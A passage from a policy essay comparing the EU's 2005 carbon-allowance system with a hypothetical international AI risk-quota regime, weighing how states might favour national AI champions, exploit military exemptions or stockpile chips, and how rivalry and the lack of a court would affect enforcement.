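| Court | The EU's courts | None | More likely for large states |

**Number of firms.** Officials in 2005 had to estimate the needs of thousands of small plants, and many of their mistakes were probably honest. A government with three developers would not have that excuse, but it would also have fewer firms to take units from if it wanted to favour one. In the earlier example, if X wanted to give X1 another 15 units without touching X2's, taking all 10 of X3's would still leave it 5 short. It would be easier to raise the national total.

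**Measurability.** Verified emissions data exposed the EU's surplus of carbon allowances within a year and a half. AI would have no comparable figures, so a government could score its champion leniently with little chance of being caught. This is probably the most important of the five differences.

If a risk quota delayed a model that the armed forces wanted, the defence ministry would join the developer in asking for more units, and it could classify the reasons. Steelworks did not raise this problem, because having to buy extra allowances did not weaken their country's defences. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that states may keep the AI chips in sensitive military data centres out of any international count. A quota system could put military projects in a separate category, but a government might then move its champion's riskiest work there.

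States competing over AI may fear that a rival will use it to dominate them. France and Germany had no such fear about cement when they competed for factories. A seven-month American lead is small enough that a few extra units a year might decide who is ahead. Barnett argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint would need international verification. He also expects that states may stockpile chips before a ban on advanced AI takes effect. A treaty that based quotas on past activity would give them another reason to stockpile, because a larger baseline would bring a larger quota.

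Rivalry helps in one way, because the United States and China already spy on each other's AI programmes and either would be quick to object if it caught the other cheating. But it might respond by inflating its own quotas instead of insisting on the limit. Finke assumes that great powers would keep to an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations, which is a weak incentive once each believes the other is cheating.

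The absence of a court has mixed effects. Poland's victory over the Commission shows that a court does not always make limits stricter, but the lawsuit at least kept the dispute within the law. Without a court, bargaining power would decide whether X may have 60 units instead of 50. The United States or China could probably get its way by threatening to leave. A state like Z, with one developer and a need for foreign chips, would probably have to accept the global body's number.
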